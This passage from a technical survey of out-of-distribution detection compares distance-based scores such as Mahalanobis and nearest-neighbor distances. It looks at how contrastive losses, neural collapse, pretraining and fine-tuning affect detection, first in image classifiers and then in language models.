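The mean runs over the other copies from the same class, and the sum runs over all other copies in the batch. The constant τ is 0.1 in the experiments below. Suppose that, besides copy i, the batch holds one copy from the same class and one from another class, and that the copy from the other class has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to copy i. If the same-class copy has a similarity of 0.6, the loss is −log(e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁵)) = 0.31. At 0.9, it is 0.02. The loss keeps falling as the same-class copy moves closer to copy i, even when it is already the closer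 of the two.

Compact classes should help the neighbor score because its threshold comes from ID images. Suppose a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images allows an angle of 25° to the k-th neighbor, a distance of 0.43. The detector then accepts an unfamiliar input at 20° (0.35). If training lowers the threshold to 10° (0.17), the detector rejects the same input. This assumes the unfamiliar input stays 20° from its k-th neighbor, which neither loss controls.

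### The 2022 comparison

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* tested both losses on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. On the contrastive networks, the Gaussian score is SSD+, a method explained below. The average FPR95 was:

| ID data | Training loss | Gaussian score | k-th neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 37.94% | 29.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Supervised contrastive | 16.52% | 11.07% |
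| ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 87.43% | 54.68% |
| ImageNet | Supervised contrastive | 63.24% | 38.47% |

On CIFAR-10, the training loss mattered more than the choice of score. Contrastive training lowered the neighbor score's FPR95 by 18 points, while replacing the Gaussian score with the neighbor score lowered FPR95 by 9 points on one network and 5 on the other. On ImageNet, changing the loss lowered FPR95 by 16 points, and changing the score lowered it by 33 or 25, depending on the network.

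The ImageNet gain came from the plant and scene datasets. FPR95 fell from 59.8% to 30.2% on iNaturalist and by about 20 points on both SUN and Places. It rose from 10.9% to 15.6% on Textures, but this may not mean detection got worse, since many Textures images show ImageNet classes. Near-OOD inputs remained difficult. With CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the network trained on CIFAR-10 with a contrastive loss had an FPR95 of 38.8% with the neighbor score and 45.5% with SSD+.

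The networks differ in more than their loss. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive network trained for 500 epochs (passes through the training data) and the cross-entropy network for 100, with different learning rates. On ImageNet, the contrastive network trained for 700 epochs. The contrastive networks also classified more accurately, reaching 95.07% on CIFAR-10 and 79.10% on ImageNet, compared with 94.21% and 75.08% for the cross-entropy networks. Normalization also confounds the comparison in the Gaussian column, because SSD+ normalizes the features and the ordinary Mahalanobis score does not.

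Müller and Hein's results suggest that the advantage is smaller than the table implies. With normalized features, their Mahalanobis score detected far-OOD inputs better on the contrastive ResNet-50 than on the ordinary one, but it detected near-OOD inputs worse.

### SSD: contrastive training without labels

Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, tested how well a detector works without class labels. Their contrastive loss pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same image and pushes apart those of different images, even images of the same class. The detector normalizes the penultimate features, groups them with k-means clustering and fits a mean and a covariance matrix to each cluster. An input's score is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster. They report that the detector matched, and sometimes beat, detectors that use labels.

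When labels exist, SSD+ uses them in training by switching to the supervised contrastive loss above. Earlier methods added a contrastive loss to cross-entropy and had to tune the weight between the two. SSD+ still uses clusters at the scoring step, where Sehwag and colleagues found that they work better than class labels. Sun and colleagues, however, describe SSD+ as fitting one Gaussian per class, so their SSD+ figures may come from a slightly different detector.

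Sehwag and colleagues also measured how well each direction of feature space, by itself, separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The directions of largest variance did worst. Ren and colleagues found the opposite on a cross-entropy network, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. Both tests are near-OOD, so the difference between near-OOD and far-OOD can't explain the disagreement. The training loss might explain it, because training without labels need not put the differences between classes into the directions of largest variance. But the two tests also swap the ID and OOD datasets, which might explain it instead.

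### CIDER: pushing the classes apart

Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) argue in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that the supervised contrastive loss leaves the classes too close together. Many OOD inputs land between classes, as a fox might land between cats and dogs. If the cat and dog directions are 60° apart, an input midway between them is 30° from each. Widening the angle to 90° puts that input 45° from each, which makes it easier to detect.

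Their method, CIDER, keeps a prototype μ_c for each of the K classes. This is a unit vector that follows a moving average of the class's normalized head outputs z. The loss has two parts:

L_comp = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(z_i · μ_c(i) / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i · μ_j / τ) ]

L_dis = (1/K) Σ_i log [ (1/(K − 1)) Σ_(j≠i) exp(μ_i · μ_j / τ) ]

CIDER minimizes L_dis + 2 L_comp. The compactness loss L_comp falls as each image's features move towards its own prototype and away from the others. The dispersion loss L_dis falls as the prototypes move apart.

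On a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-100, the neighbor score's average FPR95 over five OOD datasets was 60.2% after supervised contrastive training and 46.9% after CIDER. The Gaussian score improved from 67.2% to 44.4%, making it better than the neighbor score. This is better evidence that the loss affects detection than the 2022 comparison, because both networks followed the same 500-epoch recipe and had almost equal accuracy (75.11% and 75.35%).

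The gain depends heavily on one dataset, though. On LSUN, the neighbor score's FPR95 fell from 49.0% to 16.2%, while on Places it fell by only 1 point. The AUROC on Places dropped from 77.6% to 73.4%, slightly below the 74.2% of MSP on an ordinary cross-entropy network. In an ablation, adding the dispersion loss to the compactness loss raised the average AUROC from 85.7% to 87.7%, but the average excluding LSUN fell by 0.2 points.

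Ming and colleagues also measured angles on CIFAR-10. The last column shows how much further from its nearest prototype an average OOD image lies than an average ID image:

| Training loss | Between class prototypes | From image to own prototype | Extra angle of OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 12.0° |
| Supervised contrastive | 75.5° | 22.1° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 42.5° |

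The classes became only 3° tighter, while the prototypes moved 20° further apart and the extra angle more than tripled. The gain in these networks therefore seems to come more from separating the classes than from making each one tighter. The prototypes have little room to move further apart, because ten directions can be at most 96.4° apart on average.

### Equal training time, different losses

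Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, trained a ResNet-18 with four losses for the same number of epochs, five times each. One was the triplet loss, which takes an image a, an image p of the same class and an image n of another class:

max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + 1)

The triplet loss reaches zero once an image's squared distance to an image of another class exceeds its squared distance to one of the same class by at least 1. The detector scored each input by its distance to the nearest training vector. On CIFAR-10, the triplet network slightly beat cross-entropy on near-OOD data (AUROC 88.9% against 88.2%) and far-OOD data (92.3% against 91.0%). On ImageNet-200, it classified only 68.1% of images correctly, against 86.7% for cross-entropy. Its AUROC there was 74.4% on near-OOD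 data and 84.7% on far-OOD data.

Genç and colleagues computed scores for the other losses from class probabilities, so they compare combinations of loss and score. The benchmark of Zhang and colleagues offers a closer comparison for the triplet network, since it applies the neighbor score to a cross-entropy ResNet-18, which reached 81.6% and 93.2% on the same two ImageNet-200 groups. A loss that pulls classes together is therefore not enough to help a distance score if it also produces a poor classifier.

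### Neural collapse

Cross-entropy also makes classes compact, through neural collapse, if training continues past the point of zero training error. *MahaVar* lists the four parts of this pattern:

1. The feature vectors of each class shrink onto the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their overall mean, have equal lengths and equal angles between them, as far apart as possible. Three classes form an equilateral triangle with angles of 120°, and ten classes have angles of 96.4°.
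3. The classifier's weights for each class point in the same direction as the class mean.
4. The predicted class is the one with the nearest mean.

Researchers suggest that this pattern may help detection by leaving most of feature space empty, or harm it by erasing differences between dogs that might also have distinguished a dog from a fox.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* compares two layers of one network, with 100 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data. The projector, a later layer, had strongly collapsed, and the encoder had not. Averaged over eight other datasets, the projector's features gave a lower detection error than the encoder's (69.5% against 90.6%) but a much higher error in classifying the images of those datasets (84.4% against 57.4%). The projector can't contain more information about an image than the encoder,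 so collapse must have made the remaining information easier for the detection score to use.

If training collapses features toward their class means equally for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the Mahalanobis score does not change. For example, if training halves every deviation from the class mean in some direction, the variance and the squared deviations in that direction both fall to a quarter, so their ratio stays the same. Collapse improves this score only if deviations shrink more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. Raw nearest-neighbor distances do change, but they rank inputs better only under the same condition.

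### The center-loss ablation

Ray's comparison from May 2026 tested compactness directly by adding a center loss to the training of a CIFAR-10 network. This loss is the average squared distance between each feature vector and its class center, and it had a weight of 0.01. Adding it lowered the network's average AUROC by about 1 point. The detector's final step was a small network that combined the Mahalanobis distance with two other scores.

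The center loss raised the ratio of between-class to within-class distance from 2.5 to 7.5, while accuracy hardly changed (93.1% without it and 93.4% with it). The five runs with the center loss had average AUROCs between 92.1% and 94.5%, and the single run without it had 94.8%. If the center loss had no effect, the run without it would still score highest of the six one time in six.

The result for CIFAR-100 classes is harder to attribute to chance. The run without the center loss had an AUROC of 90.8%, while the five runs with it averaged 89.3% (standard deviation 0.4 points). The ablation lists only the combined result, so the center loss could have harmed either the Gaussian distances or the small network that combines the scores.

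Ray suggests that overly tight clusters leave less room between classes for OOD inputs, or that the covariance matrix becomes hard to invert reliably. The first explanation fits poorly with a threefold rise in the ratio of between-class to within-class distance. The second would be easy to check by comparing the eigenvalues of the two covariance matrices. A third possibility is that the center loss pulled OOD features towards the class centers.

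### Using the distances to all classes

*MahaVar*, also from May 2026, starts from an already trained network and tries to exploit its collapse. An ID image lies near one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot between classes. The distances of an OOD image tend to be more alike. The score adds this variation to the usual distance on normalized features:

S(x) = −min_c MD_c(x) + α · Var_c[MD_c(x)]

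An idealized case shows what the variance term detects. Take ten classes with unit-length means in the fully collapsed arrangement, a normalized feature vector z, and ordinary Euclidean distances:

| Position of z | Squared distances to the ten means | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| At a class mean | 0 once, 2.22 nine times | 0.44 |
| Midway between two means | 0.67 twice, 2.33 eight times | 0.44 |
| Perpendicular to all means | 2 ten times | 0 |

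In this arrangement the variance equals 4ρ/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes and ρ is the share of z's squared length in the span of the class means. The variance therefore flags inputs that leave this span, much as the residual in ViM does. It can't flag the fox between cat and dog, which only the distance to the nearest class can detect. This may be why the variance alone had an AUROC of only 59.9% in the paper's ImageNet tests.

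Averaged over three ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, adding the variance to Mahalanobis++ raised the AUROC from 87.8% to 88.6% and lowered FPR95 from 47.4% to 44.7%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 82.8% to 83.8%. The AUROC gain on ImageNet was 1.2 points for a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer but 0.3 for a ViT-B, whose 768-dimensional feature space is too small for 1,000 class means in the collapsed arrangement. This fits the theory, but the three networks differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

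The improvement is consistent but small, and it depends on α, which was tuned on OOD validation images. Raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the ResNet-50's validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%, a drop larger than the method's gain.

The two studies don't contradict each other. *MahaVar* used existing networks without varying how far they had collapsed, so it shows that a detector can use the collapsed arrangement, but not that more collapse would improve detection. Ray varied compactness, but in one network and mostly with one run per version. The center loss also pulls images towards their class centers without pushing the centers apart, whereas CIDER does both.

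### An experiment to separate loss, training length and accuracy

One could train ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with either cross-entropy or the supervised contrastive loss, for 100, 200 or 500 epochs. Five runs of each combination would give 60 networks, which should all use the same data augmentation, batch size and learning-rate schedule. Each training length needs its own runs because the learning rate is still high partway through a 500-epoch schedule. One would then compute the same four scores for every network on near-OOD and far-OOD data: the neighbor distance, the Mahalanobis distance with and without normalization, and the energy of a linear classifier trained afterwards on the frozen features.

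If the contrastive advantage at 500 epochs mostly disappears when cross-entropy networks also train for 500, training length explains the 2022 result. Comparing cross-entropy and contrastive networks that classify equally well, whatever their training length, would test whether accuracy explains it. A gap that remained in both comparisons would be due to the loss. Adding the center loss to the cross-entropy runs at several weights, and measuring the angles between and within classes each time, would show whether detection performance varies with the compactness of the classes, their spacing, or neither.

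## How pretraining and fine-tuning change the result

To build most image classifiers in use today, developers first pretrain a network on a large, general collection of images, then fine-tune it by continuing to train from those weights on the task of interest. Adding pretraining can improve detection more than switching scores does. This is the basis for a fourth view of the dispute, that the features matter more than the score.

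### A pretrained Vision Transformer in 2021

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned all the weights of ImageNet-21k-pretrained networks on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as near-OOD data. At the time, the best published AUROC for this pair was about 85%. The table gives the AUROC of MSP and of the Mahalanobis score (MD) on the penultimate layer. BiT is a family of ResNets, and MLP-Mixer uses only fully connected layers.

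| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | MSP | MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ResNet-50 | 87.01% | 81.15% | 81.71% |
| BiT, wide ResNet-101 | 91.55% | 83.69% | 90.10% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 90.40% | 90.22% | 95.31% |
| ViT-B/16 | 90.95% | 91.89% | 95.53% |
| ViT-B/16 on top of a ResNet-50 | 91.71% | 92.08% | 96.23% |

The strongest evidence that the features matter is the comparison with a network that was not pretrained. On the Wide-ResNet that Ren and colleagues trained from scratch, the best score for the same pair was the relative Mahalanobis score (RMD), with an AUROC of 81.0%. Plain MSP on the ViT-B/16 was almost 11 points higher, and replacing MSP with MD on the ViT added only another 3.6 points.

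The ViT results are also close to human performance. One of the paper's authors picked out the CIFAR-10 images from a set of 3,780 by hand and got an average AUROC of 95.9%. Some of the remaining errors come from mislabelled images in the datasets. The CIFAR-10 images that the ViT scored as most familiar include a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer.

Pretraining data alone can't explain the gain, because the BiT networks had the same pretraining data and did much worse. Accuracy can't explain it either, because the wide BiT network classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than the ViT-B/16 but scored 8 points lower at detecting unfamiliar inputs with MSP.

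When the features are very good, most of the remaining room for improvement is in how the score uses them. Fort and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of their best network, using the CIFAR-100 training images and ten labelled images of each CIFAR-10 class. It reached an AUROC of 99.46%, compared with 96.23% for MD on the same network. MD therefore fell 3.8 points short of a perfect AUROC, and at least 3.2 of those points were due to the score rather than overlap between the features. The classifier had seen examples of the OOD classes, an advantage no real detector has.

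### The same networks before and after fine-tuning

Ren and colleagues separated the two stages by computing the scores on pretrained networks first without fine-tuning and then with it. MSP is missing from the first stage because a network pretrained on other classes has no output for the CIFAR classes. The AUROC was:

| Network | ID and OOD data | MD before | RMD before | MD after | RMD after | MSP after |
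|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 67.19% | 79.91% | 94.42% | 93.09% | 92.30% |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 84.88% | 89.73% | 99.87% | 98.82% | 99.50% |
| BiT, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 86.70% | 89.87% | 94.57% | 94.94% | 85.65% |

The table omits BiT with CIFAR-100 as ID data because the paper lists identical MD and RMD figures for it before and after fine-tuning, which is probably a copying error.

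With CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data, the pretrained ViT did worse than the Wide-ResNet trained from scratch, by 8 points with MD and 1 point with RMD. Fine-tuning the ViT then raised MD by 27 points and RMD by 13. The large gains of 2021 therefore came from pretraining and fine-tuning together.

RMD led MD by almost 13 points before fine-tuning and trailed it by 1 point afterwards. With 100 classes, RMD cancels at least 669 of the ViT's 768 directions. In a network trained to distinguish thousands of other things, those directions probably contain a lot of variation unrelated to CIFAR. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes such features, which would leave RMD little to correct. Results from CLIP without fine-tuning fit the first half of this explanation, since RMD raised AUROC from 71.4% to 81.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 83.6% to 91.2% on CIFAR-10.

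Fine-tuning can also go on for too long. In the genomics task, Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer by hiding 15% of the letters in DNA sequences and having it predict them. After fine-tuning, they reported an AUROC of 77.5% for MD, up from 64.8% for a convolutional network without pretraining, but they had chosen the checkpoint using OOD data. In the experiments of Ren and colleagues, MD peaked at 77.5% early in fine-tuning and fell to 55.9% by the end, while RMD and MSP both finished at 72.0%. The benefit to MD was therefore larger than the benefit to RMD and MSP, but only MD's depended on knowing when to stop.

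### Foundation models with ImageNet as ID data

The pattern in RMD largely holds in the 2026 comparison by Janiak and colleagues of 22 networks with ImageNet-1k as ID data. Five of these networks had no final training stage on ImageNet-1k labels, and RMD lowered the average FPR95 by 9 to 20 points on four of the five. On the other 17 networks, the change ranged from 6 points better to 3 points worse, with an average improvement of less than 1 point.

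The table shows the average FPR95 over five OOD datasets for three networks before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. EVA-02 is a transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

| Pretraining | MD before | RMD before | MD after | RMD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k labels | 53.2% | 39.8% | 35.7% | 37.6% |
| EVA-02, hidden-part prediction only | 53.4% | 44.0% | 37.6% | 40.3% |
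| EVA-02, then ImageNet-21k labels | 56.5% | 36.7% | 40.8% | 40.3% |

Fine-tuning lowered MD's FPR95 by 16 to 18 points in all three cases. In the second row, the fine-tuned version also takes larger images, so the labels may not account for all of the gain. In the third row, RMD did better before fine-tuning than after, so a pretrained network can sometimes be used without fine-tuning if the score suits it.

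DINOv2, the fifth network without ImageNet-1k fine-tuning, is the exception. It learned from images without any labels, and RMD raised its average FPR95 from 33.8% to 41.4%. MD already worked well on DINOv2, so some of the useful signal may lie in directions that RMD gives little weight.

Higher accuracy did not reliably mean better detection across these networks. With MD, a ViT-B/16 with 78.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 35.7%, while a large DeiT3 with 85.7% accuracy had 36.6%. The choice of score also mattered. Across the twelve fine-tuned transformers compared earlier, replacing MSP with MD lowered the average FPR95 by 15.5 points. With MD, the best of those networks had an FPR95 20.4 points lower than the worst.

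### Local dimension and spectral slope

Janiak and colleagues propose the product m·|s| as a property of the features that might predict detection if accuracy doesn't. They also use it to guide their choice of normalization.

The first factor is the local intrinsic dimensionality m. If r_j is the distance from a feature vector z to its j-th nearest neighbor, the estimate is

m(z) = −1 / [ (1/k) Σ_j log(r_j / r_k) ], with j running from 1 to k

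and m is its average over the dataset, with k = 50. In a space of m dimensions, the number of neighbors within a radius r grows as r^m. Halving the radius therefore leaves half of the neighbors on a line, a quarter on a plane and about a thousandth in ten dimensions. It follows that r_j / r_k is roughly (j/k)^(1/m), so each logarithm is log(j/k)/m. The average of log(j/k) is close to −1, and the formula returns approximately m.

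The spectral slope s is the slope of the line log λ_i = a + s·i, fitted to the within-class variances λ_i sorted from largest to smallest. If s = −0.005, each direction has 0.5% less variance than the one before it, and the first of 768 directions has about 46 times the variance of the last. If m is also 20, m·|s| is 0.1.

Networks with a lower product had a lower FPR95 with the Mahalanobis scores. In slides for the paper, Janiak and colleagues put the correlation at about −0.85. The negative sign is consistent with a lower product being better if the slope is kept negative, as it is in their plots.

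They explain the product as a trade-off. If the data spread into few local directions, detection needs very compact classes. If they spread into many, an OOD input has more ways to deviate, so looser classes are good enough. But the paper also treats a steep slope as a sign of compact classes, because the variation within a class is then concentrated in a few directions. At a fixed m, a lower product means a flatter slope and so looser classes. The explanation suggests that looser classes should do worse, but the correlation is in the opposite direction.

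Their second explanation fits the direction of the effect better. They write the Mahalanobis distance as the squared length of the deviation from the class mean, times a stretch factor Σ_i p_i/λ_i, where p_i is the share of the squared length that lies along direction i. With variances of 4 and 0.25, the factor is 0.25 for a deviation along the first direction and 4 along the second. With equal variances, it is the same for every deviation. A steep spectrum can therefore make the scores of ID inputs vary more, which makes them harder to separate from OOD scores. The evidence for this is moderate. When Janiak and colleagues rescaled the feature lengths of each network, a fitted formula based on m, s and the curvature of the spectrum had a median rank correlation of 0.54 with the variability of the ID scores, and the correlation differed widely between networks.

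A correlation across networks can't show that the slope causes anything, and here there is a direct argument that it doesn't. Multiply every feature vector by an invertible matrix A and refit the detector. The new distance is

(A(z − μ_c))ᵀ (A C Aᵀ)⁻¹ A(z − μ_c) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

which is the old distance. Now choose A so that it divides each eigenvector direction by its standard deviation. Every within-class variance becomes 1, the slope becomes zero and so does the product, yet every input keeps exactly the same score. The slope must therefore accompany some other property that matters, such as heavy tails or classes of different shapes, which such a matrix cannot remove.

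The sample is also small, and several of the networks come from the same families, so they are not independent observations. Janiak and colleagues also correlated about a dozen spectral and dimensional measures with detection, and the best of many candidates tends to look better than it is. A fair test would be to compute the product for new families of networks before running any detector on them. All the results so far concern vision networks with ImageNet as ID data.

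### Small changes in the training recipe

Networks with the same architecture and pretraining data can differ greatly in how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. Müller and Hein (2024), in *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection*, evaluated 296 Vision Transformers. Of these, 222 were pretrained on the labels of ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k with varying augmentation, dropout and weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small). The rest started from CLIP. All were fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k as the last step.

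ImageNet-21k pretraining combined with MD gave the best results on NINCO, with FPR95 below 30% for the best networks. Networks with the same pretraining had an FPR95 of about 45% to 60% with the maximum logit. Many of the networks that did well on NINCO with MD failed on the simple artificial images of Bitterwolf and colleagues, and whether they failed depended mostly on the learning rate during fine-tuning. For most pretrained checkpoints, a rate of 0.01 gave an FPR95 near zero on the artificial images. A rate of 0.03 always gave at least 30%, although some of those networks were among the most accurate in the study.

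This favors the view that features matter most, since the score was the same throughout. However, *Mahalanobis++*, a later paper by the same researchers, weakens that view. It traced failures of this kind to variation in feature length, and dividing each vector by its length fixed much of the problem without retraining. The failures therefore came partly from how the score handled the features.

Among the networks in this study trained only on ImageNet-1k, accuracy correlated strongly with the maximum logit's detection performance on NINCO (τ = 0.88). Janiak and colleagues compared networks from many different training pipelines, where accuracy can rise for reasons that don't help detection.

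The two studies also report different results for CLIP. Müller and Hein found that MD's FPR95 was commonly above 90% on their CLIP networks, while the three CLIP networks of Janiak and colleagues each averaged between 30% and 40% over five datasets. The networks differ in pretraining data and fine-tuning recipe, so CLIP pretraining alone is a poor predictor of how well a distance-based detector will work.

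Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, asked whether the features can be used to choose a score. They compared 22 scores on VGG-13 networks trained from scratch and on fine-tuned ViTs, with four small image datasets as ID data. On VGG-13, energy and the maximum logit did best on near-OOD data, but scores based on feature geometry improved relative to them as the OOD data became less similar to the ID data. On the ViTs, most of the best scores measured the part of the features that a low-dimensional model fails to capture, as ViM does. The two groups of networks differ in both architecture and pretraining, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

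Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then described each network by eight measures of neural collapse and trained a model to predict a shortlist of good scores from those measures. When the model was trained on VGG-13 and applied to ResNet-18, its shortlists fell short of the best available score by 55% to 80% less than the strongest single fixed choice did. But on fine-tuned ViTs and on 47 ImageNet networks, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well as the model's. The two researchers also cite an earlier study by Krumpl and colleagues of 56 training recipes for ResNet-50, in which no detector was best for every recipe.

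### Classes the network has already seen

Pretraining may improve detection because the pretraining data already contains the classes used as unfamiliar inputs. ImageNet-21k covers thousands of everyday things, including cats, trucks and airplanes, so a ViT pretrained on it and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 has already learned to recognize the CIFAR-10 classes it is tested on. The overlap is especially clear in *OODformer* (2021), where all the networks were pretrained on ImageNet and one of the OOD test sets consists of resized ImageNet images.

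If a network has learned to tell cars from buses, its feature vectors for cars probably form a cluster separate from those of the CIFAR-100 classes. A distance score would then detect cars because the network has learned to recognize them, and the score might do much worse on a class the network has not learned. Fort and colleagues showed how much this prior learning can help when they used CLIP, without fine-tuning, to compare each image with the names of the classes. With only the CIFAR-100 names, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 69.5%. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 names raised it to 94.7%, which is only possible if CLIP already recognizes those classes.

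Their comparison of pretraining with and without labels is less conclusive. With MD, a ViT pretrained without labels reached 88.8%, and one pretrained with labels reached 93.1%. They stopped fine-tuning the second ViT early so that the two had almost the same accuracy. Labels seem to help, but the ViT pretrained without them still did well, and it may have seen the same kinds of object.

Other results suggest that overlap is not the whole explanation. The BiT networks and the ViTs of Fort and colleagues were pretrained on the same data, and so had the same overlap, but the ViTs gained far more. In the results of Janiak and colleagues, pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped least on SSB-hard, even though the OOD images there come from ImageNet-21k categories. Compared with training a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1k alone, pretraining it lowered MD's FPR95 from 84.3% to 75.9% on SSB-hard, from 55.7% to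 40.5% on NINCO and from 20.6% to 5.8% on iNaturalist. Many SSB-hard images are really ID, which limits the possible gain. Even allowing for them, pretraining removed only about a fifth of the avoidable errors on SSB-hard, while FPR95 fell by 27% of its original value on NINCO and by 72% on iNaturalist.

The genomics result supports the same conclusion, with two qualifications. The test bacteria were not in the pretraining data, but Fort and colleagues did include unlabelled validation sequences, some of which came from other bacteria outside the ten training classes. The network's architecture also differed from the baseline's.

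Two pretraining runs could settle whether pretraining improves detection on CIFAR through general features or because the network has already learned the classes. The first would remove five of the CIFAR-10 classes from ImageNet-21k, along with their subcategories and any other images that show them, and the second would remove the other five. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, each CIFAR-10 class would be new to one network and known to the other, so one could compare the AUROC for the same images in both cases. With MD, a network trained from scratch reaches about 75% on CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10, and a pretrained ViT reaches about 95%. If the AUROC for new classes stayed near 95%, general features would explain the gain. If it fell most of the way back to 75%, the gain would come mainly from having already learned the classes. A third run could keep all the images but replace the labels of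 the ten classes with broad ones such as "animal" and "vehicle", to test whether seeing the classes is enough or the network has to learn them by name.

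## Distance detectors on language model features

An image classifier gives a distance detector one feature vector per image and a class label for each training image. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces one vector per token. It doesn't directly provide class labels. The detector therefore needs a rule for turning the token vectors into one vector and a substitute for class labels.

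### From tokens to one vector

The simplest way to get one vector for a text is to use the vector of a single token. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) uses the second-to-last-layer vector of a special token at the start of the text. The other common method is to average the vectors of all tokens. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which screens prompts for software built on language models, does this at the second-to-last layer. Its two classes, "safe" and "unsafe", share one covariance matrix.

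A model that generates text has no classes, so Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fit one Gaussian to the averaged vectors of all training texts. Their relative score (RMD) is the distance to this Gaussian minus the distance to a second one, fitted to a large collection of English web pages. General text is a more plausible stand-in for unfamiliar inputs than the training data that the image version uses.

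Averaging a text's token features can hide what is unusual about it. In a two-feature example from *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026), familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. *AP-OOD* instead learns weight vectors w from ID data and weights each token z in proportion to exp(β w · z), where β is a constant. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar text's token near (1, 1) gets 98% of the weight, and the weighted average is about (0.96, 0.96). The unfamiliar text's tokens get equal weight and still average to (0, 0). With β = 0 and as many weight vectors as features, the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

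The counterpart of softmax confidence for generated text is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p_t)

Here p_t is the probability the model gave to the t-th of the T tokens it generated. Two tokens with probabilities of 50% and 12.5% have a perplexity of 4. A high perplexity means the model gave low probabilities, on average, to the tokens it generated.

### Intent detection

Intent detection is the text task closest to image classification. CLINC150, the set of chatbot requests used to test SNGP, has 150 intents with about 100 training requests each. The OOD inputs are requests that fit none of the intents. Ren and colleagues tested their relative score on it in 2021 with BERT, a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden words. The AUROC was:

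| BERT | MD | RMD | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 75.48% | 91.98% | – |
| Fine-tuned on the intents | 97.92% | 97.62% | 96.99% |

RMD's large lead disappears after fine-tuning, as it does with the ViT on CIFAR-100. The three scores end up within one point of each other, so the choice of score matters much less than fine-tuning.

*Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) found a slightly larger advantage for MD with RoBERTa, a BERT variant pretrained on more data. Over ten runs on CLINC150, the average AUROC was 98.4% for MD and 97.1% for MSP, and FPR95 was 7.3% and 12.5%. An ordinary fine-tuned BERT with MD reached an AUROC of 97.3%, about the same as SNGP's 96.9%, without SNGP's changes to the network. Some of the remaining errors came from wrong labels, and others from requests close to a known intent,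 such as asking to read a friend's text message when the known intent covers only sending one.

After fine-tuning, OOD requests stood out in the low-variance directions, from about the 150th onwards. They did not in the pretrained RoBERTa or in a convolutional network. This agrees with Kamoi and Kobayashi, but it does not fit the explanation that low-variance directions matter mainly for far-OOD data, because CLINC150's unfamiliar requests are near-OOD: they are short messages to the same kind of assistant.

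It may also explain the BERT results. With 150 classes, RMD keeps at most 149 directions and cancels the rest. Before fine-tuning, the directions it cancels would mostly add noise. After fine-tuning, they would contain part of the signal, so cancelling them would make detection slightly worse. This link is tentative because the two experiments used different models, and the high-variance directions need not be the ones that separate the class means.

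### When fine-tuning hurts

For other kinds of unfamiliar text, fine-tuning makes detection worse. Uppaal and colleagues compared RoBERTa before and after ten epochs of fine-tuning with cross-entropy. 20 Newsgroups consists of online discussion posts, RTE of sentence pairs for a reasoning task, and IMDB and SST-2 of film reviews. NewsCategory consists of news items, with some topics held out as OOD. The AUROC was:

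| ID data | OOD data | MD, pretrained | k-th neighbor, pretrained | MD, fine-tuned | k-th neighbor, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 100.0% | 100.0% | 94.5% | 92.2% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 99.6% | 96.7% | 89.3% | 86.5% |
| NewsCategory | NewsCategory, other topics | 55.0% | 81.6% | 87.7% | 92.5% |

The angles between feature vectors explain much of this. In the pretrained model, the average angle between the class means of 20 Newsgroups was only 1.5°, and a typical post lay 4.3° from its own class mean. The dataset formed one tight cluster, so text from another source fell outside it, but a new topic from the same source fell inside. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the class means were 91° apart. New topics became easier to detect, while text from other sources fell between the classes.

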